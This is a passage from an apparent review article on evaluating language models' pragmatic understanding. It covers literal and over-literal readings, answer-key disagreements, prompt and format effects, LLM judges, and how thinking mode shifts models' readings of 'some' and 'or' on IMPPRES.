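| Native speakers (600 answers) | 23% | 9% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash (180 answers) | 13% | 4% |
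| All eight models (1,440 answers) | 50% | 26% |

On average, the models read remarks too literally about three times as often as people did, but Gemini did so less than half as often as people. More than half of Gemini's errors were on humour items. In most of those errors, it chose an unrelated line instead of the scripted punchline, which was also the most common mistake people made.

These rates give a rough idea of how much literal reading could distort another test. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 questions depend on an implied meaning, and the answer key follows the pragmatic reading. At Gemini's rate, literal errors would lower a model's score by less than one point. At the average rate for the eight models, they would lower it by about five points, enough to change the ranking of two models with similar memories.

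### Prompts, thinking and training

Cao and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt, each in three wordings. The plain prompt asked for an answer directly. The other two had the model write some reasoning, then answer with that reasoning in view. The chain-of-thought prompt told it to think step by step, and the theory-of-mind prompt asked about the speaker's thoughts, feelings or intentions.

| English, average of all 11 tasks | Plain | Chain of thought | Theory of mind |
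|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 93.5% | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.2% | 82.9% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.2% | 73.7% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.8% | 67.4% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 58.1% | 58.2% |

Chain of thought helped most with the yes-or-no exchanges, adding 4.5 points on average across the two languages. The theory-of-mind prompt helped most with television dialogue, where it added 4.6 points. It also reduced the share of errors that were literal readings, whereas chain of thought slightly increased it. The most effective theory-of-mind wording asked what the speaker meant "beyond the literal meaning of what is said". Because this wording hints that the correct answer is nonliteral, some of the gain may come from the hint and not from better reasoning about the speaker.

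The researchers turned off the models' thinking or set it to the minimum so that it would not interfere with the prompts. The scores therefore don't show how Gemini, DeepSeek or the Qwen models perform with thinking on. Thinking may also change how they read words such as "some" and "or".

Training can also reduce the weakness. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B write 6,000 practice questions and keep the half it was most confident in. They then trained the model to consider what a speaker would have said if they had meant something else, the same comparison that leads from "some of the students passed" to "not all". Accuracy rose from 81.7 to 85.8 per cent on the materials Hu and colleagues had used, and from 82.7 to 86.5 per cent on the yes-or-no exchanges, within a point of the available estimates for people.

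Similar training without the comparison raised the scores to 84.6 and 84.3 per cent, so practice alone accounts for much of the gain. The margins of error are wide, at nearly three points either way on the first benchmark. Still, the model improved without human-labelled examples or a stronger model to learn from, so it probably already had much of the necessary knowledge but was not applying it.

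### Reading too much into a remark

Models can also infer more than a speaker meant. In the benchmark by Arai and Ren, the same question appears in different scenes. "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a stern father says it to a daughter who is playing a game. When a panicked student says it to classmates, it suggests that the student hasn't finished. The model reads one scene and chooses among five interpretations. Each of the four wrong ones would fit the question in another setting, so the model can't find the answer from the wording alone.

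Arai and Ren used GPT-4o to help write 300 everyday questions and to generate the scenes and interpretations. They had people check the results and kept the 819 items on which at least four out of five annotators chose the same interpretation, which became the correct answer. On the 400 hardest items, people averaged 88 per cent. The best of 12 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67 per cent, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 65. GPT-5 and GPT-4o both scored 62. The paper's introduction lists GPT-4o as the best model, with 76 per cent on the hard items, but the results table and the discussion of those results both place it behind o3, so 62 per cent is the more reliable figure.

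The 21-point gap between o3 and people is wider than a random sample of items would have produced. Arai and Ren chose the hard items partly because models and annotators agreed less on them, or because annotators had rejected GPT-4o's original interpretation. Choosing items on which models differ from people almost automatically lowers the models' scores. The human score appears to come from the annotators whose votes set the answer key, and if so, it could not have fallen below 80 per cent. On the full set of 819 items, GPT-4o scored 82 per cent.

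The errors show how a model's interpretation can differ from people's. In one scene, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks for the volume to be turned down. People took this as a request for less noise, but a model took it as an apology for disregarding the child's love of music.

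The selection of hard items probably makes such over-reading look more common than it is, since many of them include an interpretation that GPT-4o wrote and people rejected. Even so, the examples show that a model can lose points by inferring too much when a question has a literal answer key. Small models benefited most from prompts with instructions to reason from the plain question to the context, avoid unsupported inferences and assume good intentions. GPT-5-nano's score rose from 41 to 73 per cent on the full set, but larger models' scores hardly changed.

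Models seem much weaker on *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether they can name a speaker's main emotion in 300 scenes involving sarcasm, evasion and other indirect remarks. The best of seven models scored 25 per cent, while guessing among the eight emotions would give 12.5. The paper's figure of 54 per cent for people is the share of scenes on which exactly two of three annotators agreed, so it doesn't measure accuracy. When one sibling told another, "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go; I can make dinner again," the three annotators chose sadness, surprise and joy.

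The scoring also counted unreadable responses as wrong, and these made up 37 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to the basic prompt. Counting only readable answers would raise its score from 13 per cent to about 21 per cent. The models may well be poor at naming emotions, but we can't tell from these results how far behind people they are.

### Guessing without answer options

Test writers don't have to choose wrong options if they use the party game Wavelength, because players answer with a number. One player sees a target on a scale from 0 to 100 between two opposites, such as hot and cold, and gives a short clue. The other guesses the number. One person gave the clue "early winter" for a target of 70 on that scale, and other people's guesses averaged 76. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Same Wavelength?*, collected 40 human guesses for each of 100 problems and gave the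 same clues to models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The strongest models came about as close to the targets as people did, and the best model in each family usually had a correlation above 0.9 with the average human guess. That standard is demanding because averaging 40 guesses cancels out many individual errors. But the models' guesses varied less than people's. A model may consistently give one interpretation of a clue that people read in several ways, and an average hides that difference.

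Giving clues proved harder. For a target of 60 between short and long, the open model Qwen3-32B offered "jeans", which led people to guess 84 on average. The researchers improved its clues with a method based on the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical account of how speakers and listeners reason about each other. The model produces 32 possible clues and weights each one as follows:

weight of a clue = probability that the model would give it for this target × probability that a listener would guess the target from it

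If the model is five times as likely to say "jeans" as "novella", but a listener is ten times as likely to reach the target from "novella", the method gives "novella" twice the weight of "jeans". In the test, the method produced "novella", and people guessed 49, much nearer to 60. With human listeners, the average error fell from 15.5 points to 11.9, or to 11.6 when the model also reasoned step by step. Human clues had a lower average error of 9.0, although the researchers had selected the best of several for each problem.

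In the game Wavelength, players know that every clue is a hint and that their partner wants them to succeed. Ordinary conversation has no such guarantee, and GPT-5.4 recognised far fewer implicatures than people did in the telephone conversations that Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues used. Most direct tests are closer to the game, because the model can tell from a question such as "What is he trying to convey?" that there is something to interpret. A memory question about whether B finished the slides gives no such cue, so a model that does well on direct tests may still miss the hint there.

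## How much does the score depend on the answer key and the answer format?

People often disagree about what a remark implies, so a model's score depends partly on whose reading the answer key follows. The score also depends on the answer format. In one experiment, adding four words to the prompt raised a model's score from about 1 per cent to about 80 per cent.

### How far people disagree

"Some" often suggests "not all", but many similar word pairs produce a weaker inference or none. In *Scalar diversity* (2016), van Tiel, van Miltenburg and colleagues measured this by showing people a statement and asking whether the speaker implied that a stronger one was false. In one item, reproduced in *A Link Between Local Enrichment and Scalar Diversity*, a character says that a student is intelligent, and participants decide whether, according to the speaker, the student is not brilliant.

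Across 43 word pairs, the share of people who drew the inference ranged from 4 to 100 per cent. According to Linglib's *Scalar Diversity*, which documents the study's data, everyone took "cheap" to imply "not free", but hardly anyone took "content" to imply "not happy". An answer key that expected the inference for every pair would mark nearly everyone wrong on "content". People often don't draw the inference even from "some", the textbook example. *Development of Quantitative and Temporal Scalar Implicatures in a Felicity Judgment Task* cites a survey of ten experiments in which the average rate was 56.5 per cent for "some" and 35 per cent for "or".

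Some of this disagreement is between people who consistently interpret "some" in different ways. Heyman and Schaeken (2015), in *Some Differences in Some*, had participants judge 20 sentences such as "Some oaks are trees", which is true on the literal reading and false on the pragmatic one. One group consistently chose the pragmatic reading, another the literal reading, and a third switched between the two. A model that always reads "some" literally may therefore resemble a real group of people, even if it scores poorly against a key based on the majority's answers.

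### Agreeing with the majority or matching the spread

Suppose a test uses four word pairs, from which 90, 60, 40 and 10 per cent of people draw the inference. A majority key counts "yes" as correct for the first two and "no" for the others. Three invented models answer each question many times:

| Share of "yes" answers | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Score against majority key | Average distance from people |
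|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 60% | 40% | 10% | 75% | – |
| Model M | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 25 points |
| Model D | 90% | 60% | 40% | 10% | 75% | 0 points |
| Model Y | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

People average only 75 per cent when scored against their own majority answer, because a minority disagrees on every question. Model D reproduces the human pattern exactly and gets the same score. Model M appears to beat people by 25 points, although its answers don't show that the middle two pairs are open to debate.

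The better measure depends on the model's purpose. An assistant that has to act on a request needs the most likely reading, which a majority key rewards. Someone who wants to predict how the public will interpret a notice needs the spread of readings, which a single answer per question cannot show.

Majority labels are also unreliable when readers are almost evenly split. If 55 per cent of all readers would draw an inference, most members of a 25-person panel will not draw it about 31 per cent of the time.

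Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*, urge researchers to test whether models capture the variation in people's interpretations, not only whether they read pragmatically. Lombardi and Lenci (2026), in *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, likewise criticise comparisons that assume a single correct interpretation. Their *Evaluating Conversational Implicatures in Large Language Models. Pragmatics or Theory of Mind?* (2026) gives the example "John and Jerry bought a piano", which suggests that they bought one together, although they could have bought one each. A test designer can avoid such disputes by keeping only items on which most people agree, but the test then leaves out remarks that people interpret differently.

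Answer options can also leave out the reading a careful person would choose. In one item from Kang's *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs* (2026), Alex says, "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board." According to the answer key, this implies that Carolyn didn't paint it, and the only other option is that she did. Kang acknowledges that a reader might conclude neither. The 20 participants chose the intended reading just over 90 per cent of the time overall, but only 79 per cent for roundabout descriptions such as "The intruders were the reason behind the passing of the victims".

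### Mistakes in the key

Some answer keys contain errors. In *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*, Korde and Resnik (2025) set out to repeat the test by Ruis and colleagues with newer models, then looked closely at its yes-or-no exchanges. These come from English-language practice tests and film scripts, and linguistics undergraduates labelled them. In one exchange, a speaker asks, "Have you found another school for the children?" and the other replies, "We're still shopping around." The key gives "yes", although the reply plainly suggests "no".

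Other items contain no implicature. "All the time, sir" directly answers "Did he ever fall back on a run?", even without the word "yes", so a model can get this right without inferring anything. The scripts may also have been in the models' training data.

In the repeated test, GPT-4o scored 83 per cent, Llama 3.3 70B 84 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 86 without sample questions, all close to the human average of 86. Wrong labels may partly explain why these scores are so close, since even a perfect reader would lose points on them.

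### When people and theory disagree

An answer key can follow either what people do or what a linguistic theory predicts, and the two may conflict. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies presuppositions in sentences with "if". "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up" takes for granted that John has a sister, whether or not he flies. "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" may take for granted only that John has a wetsuit *if* he is a diver.

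On one account, listeners choose between these readings by comparing two probabilities:

P(John has a wetsuit) and P(John has a wetsuit, given that he is a scuba diver)

If the second is much higher, they limit the presupposition to the case where John is a diver. If the condition makes little difference, as with flying and having a sister, they take the presupposition to be true outright.

The researchers paired each of 30 possessions and relatives with a relevant, a somewhat relevant and an irrelevant condition, making 90 sentences. The raters were 120 people and four models. They assumed that the speaker was honest and cooperative, and rated how likely the presupposition was to be true on a scale from 0 to 7. Some participants also saw a brief detail about the person, such as a home city.

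People gave lower ratings when the condition was irrelevant, especially if the possession was uncommon. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave their highest ratings to exactly those sentences:

| Average rating without added context | Relevant | Somewhat relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.60 | 6.53 | 6.93 |
| GPT-5 | 5.83 | 5.93 | 6.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.37 | 6.20 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.60 | 4.83 | 5.17 |

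One such sentence is "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit." GPT-5 gave it a 6, the same rating as the sentence about a scuba diver. Azin and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5 relied on the possessive word and ignored the condition. But the account above supports a high rating. Liking coffee has no bearing on owning a wetsuit, so a listener who trusts the speaker should conclude that Sara owns one. The participants seem to have relied instead on how common wetsuits are. GPT-5 therefore does badly when the answer key is the human ratings, but rather well when the key is based on the theory.

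Which model most resembles people depends on the measure. Qwen's ratings put the sentences in the most human-like order, but the match was weak, with a correlation of 0.25 without context and 0.38 with it, where 1 would mean the same order. Llama's ratings were closest in size to the human averages, differing by 1.14 points, compared with 1.90 for Gemini.

The study also had Claude Haiku 4 mark the models' written reasoning against a checklist of more than 50 yes-or-no questions drawn from linguistic theory. With context, GPT-5 met 63 per cent of the criteria, Gemini 61, Llama 41 and Qwen 39, so the models with the least human-like ratings gave the explanations that best fitted the theory. The researchers suggest that Qwen and Llama may have matched surface patterns, but say the checklist may also reward fluent explanation. They write that context generally improved these scores, but in their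 results table all four totals fall by 7 to 12 points with context. Part of that fall comes from an extra category, on the use of context, in which every model did poorly.

### Reading probabilities or asking for a judgement

A researcher can ask a language model what a sentence implies or look at the probabilities the model assigns to words. The model calculates how likely each possible next word is, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. To test for an implicature, the researcher can supply "The movie is good" and check whether "The movie is not excellent" or "The movie is excellent" is the more likely continuation.

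Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy's *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) compared models' stated judgements with their probabilities on tasks that involved predicting words, comparing words and judging grammar. According to Cho's *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the judgements often differed from the probabilities, and the probabilities generally gave better results. The two agreed less as the prompt moved further from the plain sentence. Hu and Levy concluded that a model may have linguistic knowledge that a prompt fails to bring out.

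Probabilities are harder to interpret when the test concerns implied meaning. Suppose a speaker has just implied that a film isn't excellent, and the next sentence begins "The movie is". A model gives "excellent" a probability of 2 per cent and "not" 5 per cent. After "not", it gives "excellent" 10 per cent. The probability of "not excellent" is then 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent, a quarter of the probability of "excellent". Much of that difference comes from the extra word, though it looks like a preference for the literal reading. The speaker also has little reason to state what they have just implied, so a low probability may mean only that the continuation would be an odd thing to say.

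Cho applied both methods to scalar diversity, using 60 word pairs with 100 sentences each, which GPT-4o helped generate. The models were three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three of Alibaba's Qwen2. All are small and old by current standards, and the largest has 7 billion parameters.

The direct method compared the probabilities of the two continuations. In a yes-or-no task, the prompt asked whether the model could conclude "The movie is not excellent" from "The movie is good", then asked the same about "The movie is excellent". Cho checked which question made "Yes" more probable. In a choice task, the prompt listed both conclusions and asked for 1 or 2. Each task had three wordings, and the pragmatic answer always counted as correct.

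Models scored higher with prompts than with direct probabilities in nearly every comparison, although Cho concludes overall that neither method is consistently better. The choice task usually produced higher scores than the yes-or-no task. Qwen2 scored close to perfect on some versions of the choice task but very poorly on direct probabilities. Correlations between the methods ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, so a model's preference under one method barely predicted its preference under the other.

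A perfect score isn't clearly a good result here, because people don't draw the inference from every pair. Cho therefore also ranked the pairs by how often they prompt the inference, from most to least, and measured how steeply pragmatic answers declined along that ranking. A slope of zero means that the model treated every pair alike.

| Slope, with the simplest prompt | Direct probabilities | Yes or no | Choice of 1 or 2 |
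|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small | −1.52 | −0.28 | −1.15 |
| Flan-T5 Large | −1.17 | −2.37 | −2.24 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | −0.28 | −2.06 | 0 |
| Qwen2 7B | −0.29 | −2.25 | 0 |

Qwen2 7B distinguished sharply between word pairs in the yes-or-no task but not at all in the choice task. The pragmatic conclusion was always option 1 in the choice task, and Cho doesn't report a run with the options reversed, so a preference for "1" could explain both the flat slope and the near-perfect score. When the prompt began "You are a helpful writing assistant", Qwen2 7B's slope in the choice task changed from zero to −1.91. Cho also doesn't specify whether the pairs were ordered by human answers or by the models' own answers. If they were ordered by the models' own answers, the slopes would fall automatically and could not show that the models resemble people.

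Kang also found an advantage for prompting, but tested each method on different models. Kang prompted GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 86 and 81 per cent, and used probabilities to test GPT-Neo and RoBERTa, much weaker models that scored 44 and 56 per cent. The gap could come from the method, the models or both.

### When the format is the hard part

Besides having the ability being tested, a model has to understand the instructions, keep the options apart and answer in the required form. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compare the problem to testing young children, who may know an answer but struggle to follow the question or produce the reply. Larger models handle these demands more easily, so a demanding format can exaggerate their advantage over smaller ones.

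For example, suppose a large model and a small one both interpret 80 per cent of remarks correctly, but the large model gives a usable answer 98 per cent of the time and the small one 60 per cent. If unusable answers count as wrong, they score about 78 and 48 per cent, a gap of 30 points, even though they interpret remarks equally well.

The jump from 1 per cent to 80 came from a similar problem. Three of the prompts that Korde and Resnik took from the original study began "Finish the following text:". Cohere's Command R+ rarely answered these with a "yes" or "no", and scored between 0.8 and 1.5 per cent. When they changed the instruction to "Finish the following text with yes or no:", every answer became usable and the scores rose to between 79 and 80 per cent. With the old wording plus one sample question, the model scored 62 to 66 per cent, or 73 to 75 per cent counting only usable answers.

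Software can force a model to fill in a field that accepts only "true" or "false", but this doesn't remove the effect of wording. GPT-4o averaged 80 per cent when the field's name was "answer_is_yes" and 70 per cent when it was "implicature_value". The second name is ambiguous, because "true" might mean that the answer is yes or that the reply implies something.

Reducing the demands of a task doesn't always raise the score. In Cho's experiment, even the smallest Qwen2 model did better when it was prompted than when its probabilities were measured directly. Extra instructions give a model more to process, but they can also clarify the task.

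### Judging a reply and producing one

Korde and Resnik suggest letting models continue a conversation, since people rarely ask each other outright what a remark implies. That would test whether a model can produce a suitable reply, whereas most benchmarks have it judge an interpretation someone else wrote. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) compared the two abilities on the same items in 14 models, from small open ones to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

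One task used German political questions with a false presupposition. A model's answer was correct if it rejected the presupposition. The model also had to judge whether a given reply accepted the presupposition, rejected it or left the matter unclear, and this judgment was correct if it matched that of human annotators. Only three models were tested on this task.

Another task, also in German, tested small words that carry presuppositions. In one item, Jan's mother buys a pear and two bananas, and Jan receives "the" or "a" banana. "The banana" presupposes that there is only one, so "a" is correct. If she had bought only one banana, "the" would be correct. The model either filled the gap or judged a completed sentence. In an English task using logic puzzles about coloured marbles, the model supplied a missing colour or judged whether a conclusion followed.

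| Accuracy | Producing | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| False political claims: Mistral 7B | 10% | 38% |
| False political claims: GPT-4o | 38% | 63% |
| "The" or "a", "both" or "all": Qwen3 14B | 42% | 98% |
| "The" or "a", "both" or "all": GPT-4o | 67% | 92% |
| "The" or "a", "both" or "all": GPT-5 | 100% | 86% |
| Marbles: Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 51% |
| Marbles: GPT-4.1 | 69% | 41% |
| Marbles: GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |

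Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that many models judge better than they produce. Guessing explains some of that difference. A model that picks at random among three labels is right about a third of the time, close to Mistral's 38 per cent. Llama's 51 per cent on the marble puzzles is about what guessing between "true" and "false" would give, whereas a model guessing a colour would usually be wrong.

The results for small words are better evidence, because both versions offered two options. Qwen3 14B judged almost every sentence correctly but filled fewer than half the gaps correctly. Models had most trouble producing "the", perhaps because the story had just used "a". Yet they usually noticed when a completed sentence used "a" where "the" was needed. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, filled every gap correctly but misjudged some sentences.

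Format problems affected these scores too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5 per cent as a judge of marble puzzles, but only 5 per cent of its answers were readable, so nearly all of those must have been correct.

Arai and Ren report the reverse asymmetry, in which models write plausible scenes for a given implication but often fail to recover the implication from a scene. Many different scenes are acceptable, but only one answer is correct when a model must fill a gap with "the" or "a". So whether producing or interpreting language is harder depends on how many answers each task accepts.

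Researchers increasingly use one model to mark another's answers, as Azin and colleagues did with their checklist. Two linguistics students checked a sample of those marks and agreed with the judging model 79 per cent of the time and with each other 89 per cent of the time. An overall agreement rate can hide errors that fall mostly on one kind of answer. Sieker and Zarrieß's published rates for the task on false political claims imply that GPT-4o correctly labelled about 95 per cent of the replies that rejected the false claim, but only about 41 per cent of the others. This calculation assumes that GPT-4o was judging its own replies, which seems likely from the way they paired the results.

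A judge that approves too many bad replies makes poor models look better and narrows the gap between models' scores. Suppose it approves 95 per cent of good replies and 50 per cent of bad ones. A model whose replies are good 40 per cent of the time would score 68 per cent (0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 50), and one whose replies are good 60 per cent of the time would score 77. The real difference of 20 points shrinks to 9. To detect the problem, researchers need to check the judge separately on replies that people consider good and replies they consider bad, and repeat the check for each new task.

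## Do models fail logic and maths questions, or read the wording differently?

A model can reason correctly about a logic or maths question and still be marked wrong because its reading of the wording doesn't match the answer key. The words alone are supposed to determine the answer, but "some", "or" and "if" have an everyday use as well as a logical one, and readers may disagree about whether a detail in a maths problem matters.

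### One pair of sentences, two labels

In the natural language inference task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMPPRES, a dataset for this task with more than 25,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Each pair that depends on a scalar implicature has two labels, one for a literal reader and one for a pragmatic reader.

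Suppose the first sentence is "Jo ate some of the cake" and the second is "Jo didn't eat all of the cake". On the literal reading Jo may have eaten the whole cake, so the label is "neutral". A pragmatic reader takes "some" to mean "not all", so the label is "entailment". The two keys disagree on six such pairs:

| First sentence has | Second sentence has | Literal key | Pragmatic key |
|---|---|---|---|
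| some | not all | Neutral | Entailment |
| not all | some | Neutral | Entailment |
| some | all | Neutral | Contradiction |
| all | some | Entailment | Contradiction |
| not all | none | Neutral | Contradiction |
| none | not all | Entailment | Contradiction |

IMPPRES also has control pairs, such as "all" with "none", that are contradictions on both the logical and the pragmatic reading. A model that fails these has trouble with the logic itself, because the correct answer is the same on either reading.

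Jeretič and colleagues tested BERT, a language model from 2018, after training it on ordinary inference problems. Its answers on the controls were almost perfect. On the "some" and "all" pairs, 55 per cent of its answers matched the pragmatic key, 36 per cent matched the literal key and 9 per cent matched neither. Someone scoring the answers with only the literal key would have seen 36 per cent and probably concluded that BERT was bad at logic.

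However, passing the controls did not show that BERT understood every word. It treated "or" and "and" as synonyms, as well as "good" and "excellent". Neither answer key does so, so those errors were failures of basic word meaning.

### How thinking changes "some" and "or"

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, used IMPPRES to test whether thinking changes how a model reads the wording. They kept each model's trained weights the same and varied only how much it thought, so differences in training can't explain a change in its answers. For models with a thinking switch, they compared answers with thinking off, with thinking cut short after a set number of tokens, and with the model free to think for up to 8,192 tokens.

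In a typical item, a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy". The model has to say whether it would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all teenagers criticize Guy". "Yes" is the pragmatic answer and "no" is the literal one.

Thinking made the reading of "some", "or" or both more literal in 30 of 40 open models. Five models showed no significant change, four moved the other way, and one changed only in the yes-or-no format. The results for some well-known models, including several outside that group of 40, show how large the changes were:

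| Change in pragmatic answers with more thinking | "Some" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 points | −36.4 points |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +16.9 | +4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 |

The figures for the Qwen models in the table come from a small core set, with about 30 items for each word. Kou and colleagues repeated the test on 300 items for each word. On this larger set, Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic answer for "some" 38.8 per cent of the time without thinking, and thinking reduced that by 37.7 points. (The fall of 28.2 points on the core set started from a lower baseline, about 29.5 per cent.) The effect on the score depends entirely on the key:

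| Qwen3-8B on "some", 300 items | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Score under a pragmatic key | 38.8% | 1.1% |
| Score under a literal key | 61.2% | 98.9% |

Two developers could look at the same answers, and one could report that thinking had ruined the model's understanding of "some" while the other reported that thinking had nearly perfected it.

Thinking did not make the models worse at pragmatics in general. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 10.7 points on metaphors and by 17.5 on indirect answers, such as "I've been so bored at work" in reply to "Do you want a new challenge?" It also rose by 22.2 points on the presuppositions in IMPPRES, although that is a different test from answering questions with false presuppositions. On the yes-or-no exchanges that Ruis and colleagues collected, the gain was 6.5 points, which is within the margin of error.

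The contrast may arise because an indirect answer makes little sense as a reply until the listener works out what it implies. "Some teenagers criticize Guy" makes sense when read literally, so a model that checks what strictly follows from it need not look for an implied meaning.

### Yes-or-no questions and doubtful items

Part of the change in these scores comes from the question format. With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more pragmatic answers to yes-or-no questions. Kou and colleagues also asked it to choose whether the second sentence must be true, may be true or false, or must be false. In that format, its pragmatic answers on "some", "or" and modal verbs such as "can" fell by about 10 points.

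Two checks suggest that thinking mainly made Sonnet more likely to answer "yes". With thinking, it answered "yes" more often even when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence. When they reversed the question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer, its rate of pragmatic answers fell by 13 points. DeepSeek-V4 was tested only on the yes-or-no version, so the rise in its pragmatic score could have the same cause. GPT-5 also answered "yes" more often with the speaker's sentence removed. That tendency would have raised its pragmatic score, but the score fell.

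The four open models that moved towards the pragmatic reading are weak counterexamples too. For two of them, Magistral-Small and an early openPangu model, the shift was mostly a greater tendency to answer "yes". The other two, Granite-3.3 and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, moved towards the literal reading when they had three options.

Thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's pragmatic answers by 37.7 points with the original question, but raised them by 22.7 points, from almost zero, with the question reversed. The simple average is a fall of only 7.5 points, so the evidence that thinking makes this model more literal is less clear than the larger fall suggests. With three options, its pragmatic answers for "some" fell by 34 points, but the instructions were to assume the first sentence was true and decide whether the second followed. Many people would take that as a logic question and answer it literally.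 The evidence is stronger for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B, which became more literal with either wording of the yes-or-no question.

Some of the IMPPRES items are also doubtful. In one prompt, the speaker says "All teenagers criticize Guy" and the model must say whether the speaker believes "Some teenagers criticize Guy" is false. Under the pragmatic key, the correct answer is "yes", because "some" is taken to mean "some but not all". Most people would surely say "no", since a speaker who thinks all teenagers do something also thinks some of them do. Qwen3's thinking reaches "no" by the same argument, and the study counts that as a literal reading.

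If the 300 items contain the six kinds of pair in equal numbers, as the design of IMPPRES suggests, a third of them have this problem. Switching to the literal answer is an improvement on those items. But those items can't account for the whole result, because after thinking, Qwen3-8B gave almost no pragmatic answers, even on the ordinary items.

Even with thinking off, the models may not have been reasoning as Grice described, because most of them made little use of what the speaker knew. Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the speaker had checked either every object or only some of them. In all 24 scenarios they reviewed, a panel of annotators judged "some" misleading in the first case and fine in the second. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's answers differed between the two cases by only 4.2 points. Only gpt-oss-120b used the speaker's knowledge well, and its difference fell from 84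 to 62.5 points at high effort.

A rerun of the cancellation test by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues supports this doubt. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B recognised every scalar implicature but fewer than half of the cancellations. With it on, the model recognised 65 per cent of implicatures and 94 per cent of cancellations. Its perfect implicature score with thinking off may have come from accepting "not all" regardless of what the speaker said next.

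### Cutting the thinking short

Kou and colleagues tested when the reading changes by cutting a model's finished reasoning at successive points and making it answer from the text before each cut. For "some", Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic answer 35.8 per cent of the time with no reasoning text, 52 per cent after 128 tokens and 1.1 per cent by the end. They conclude that the model first considers the pragmatic reading and later cancels it.

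They also found an early rise in pragmatic answers when they capped the model's thinking at a fixed number of tokens. On the core set, compared with no thinking, a limit of 128 tokens raised pragmatic answers by 37 points, a limit of 512 raised them by 5, and a limit of 1,024 lowered them by 22. A benchmark that allows only brief thinking could therefore show the opposite effect from one that lets the model finish.

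The pattern varies between models. Qwen3-32B showed only the fall. Kou and colleagues report that 67 per cent of Qwen3-8B's texts on "some" led to a pragmatic answer at an early cut and a literal one at the end. This figure is weaker evidence than the average curve, because one pragmatic answer at any of up to eight cuts was enough. If a model answered at random at each of eight cuts, with a 40 per cent chance of "pragmatic" each time, 98 per cent of its texts would have at least one pragmatic answer.

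Several predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed:

- One theory holds that people need effort to draw an implicature, which suggests that more thinking should produce more pragmatic readings. For "some" and "or" it mostly produced fewer.
- They expected a fall across "some", "or" and modal verbs combined. In Qwen3-14B the combined figure rose by half a point.
- They expected larger models to become more pragmatic with thinking where small ones became more literal, but found no consistent reversal.
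- They expected words such as "technically" to come just before the change to a literal reading. Such words preceded only 21 per cent of the changes, and appeared in 39 per cent of the texts where the reading didn't change.
- They expected unrelated text before the question to reduce pragmatic readings when thinking was off. About 2,000 words of it lowered them in Qwen3-8B but raised them in Qwen3-14B.

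They had also predicted that the literal habit would come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, most of the change came earlier, when developers trained the model on examples of written-out thinking. With thinking turned off, its share of pragmatic readings of "some" fell from 76 to 40 per cent at that stage. In Tülu-3, another open model, the share fell from 46 to 14 per cent when developers trained the model on preferences between answers. So training can make two models read "some" differently, even if both have thinking turned off.

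Four planned remedies failed too. A fifth, unregistered remedy took the model's answer after 128 tokens of thinking on questions about "some" and "or". It raised Qwen3-8B's score under the pragmatic key from 1.2 to 20.5 per cent. Most answers were still literal, and the remedy would lower the score on any such question with a literal key.

### "If" and "only if"

"If" causes more trouble than "some" because in everyday conversation listeners add different things to its literal meaning in different sentences. "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" usually implies that you won't get the money unless you mow the lawn, an inference linguists call conditional perfection. "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" implies that there is pizza whether or not you're hungry. Linguists call this kind of sentence a biscuit conditional, after the philosopher J. L. Austin's example about biscuits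 on a sideboard.

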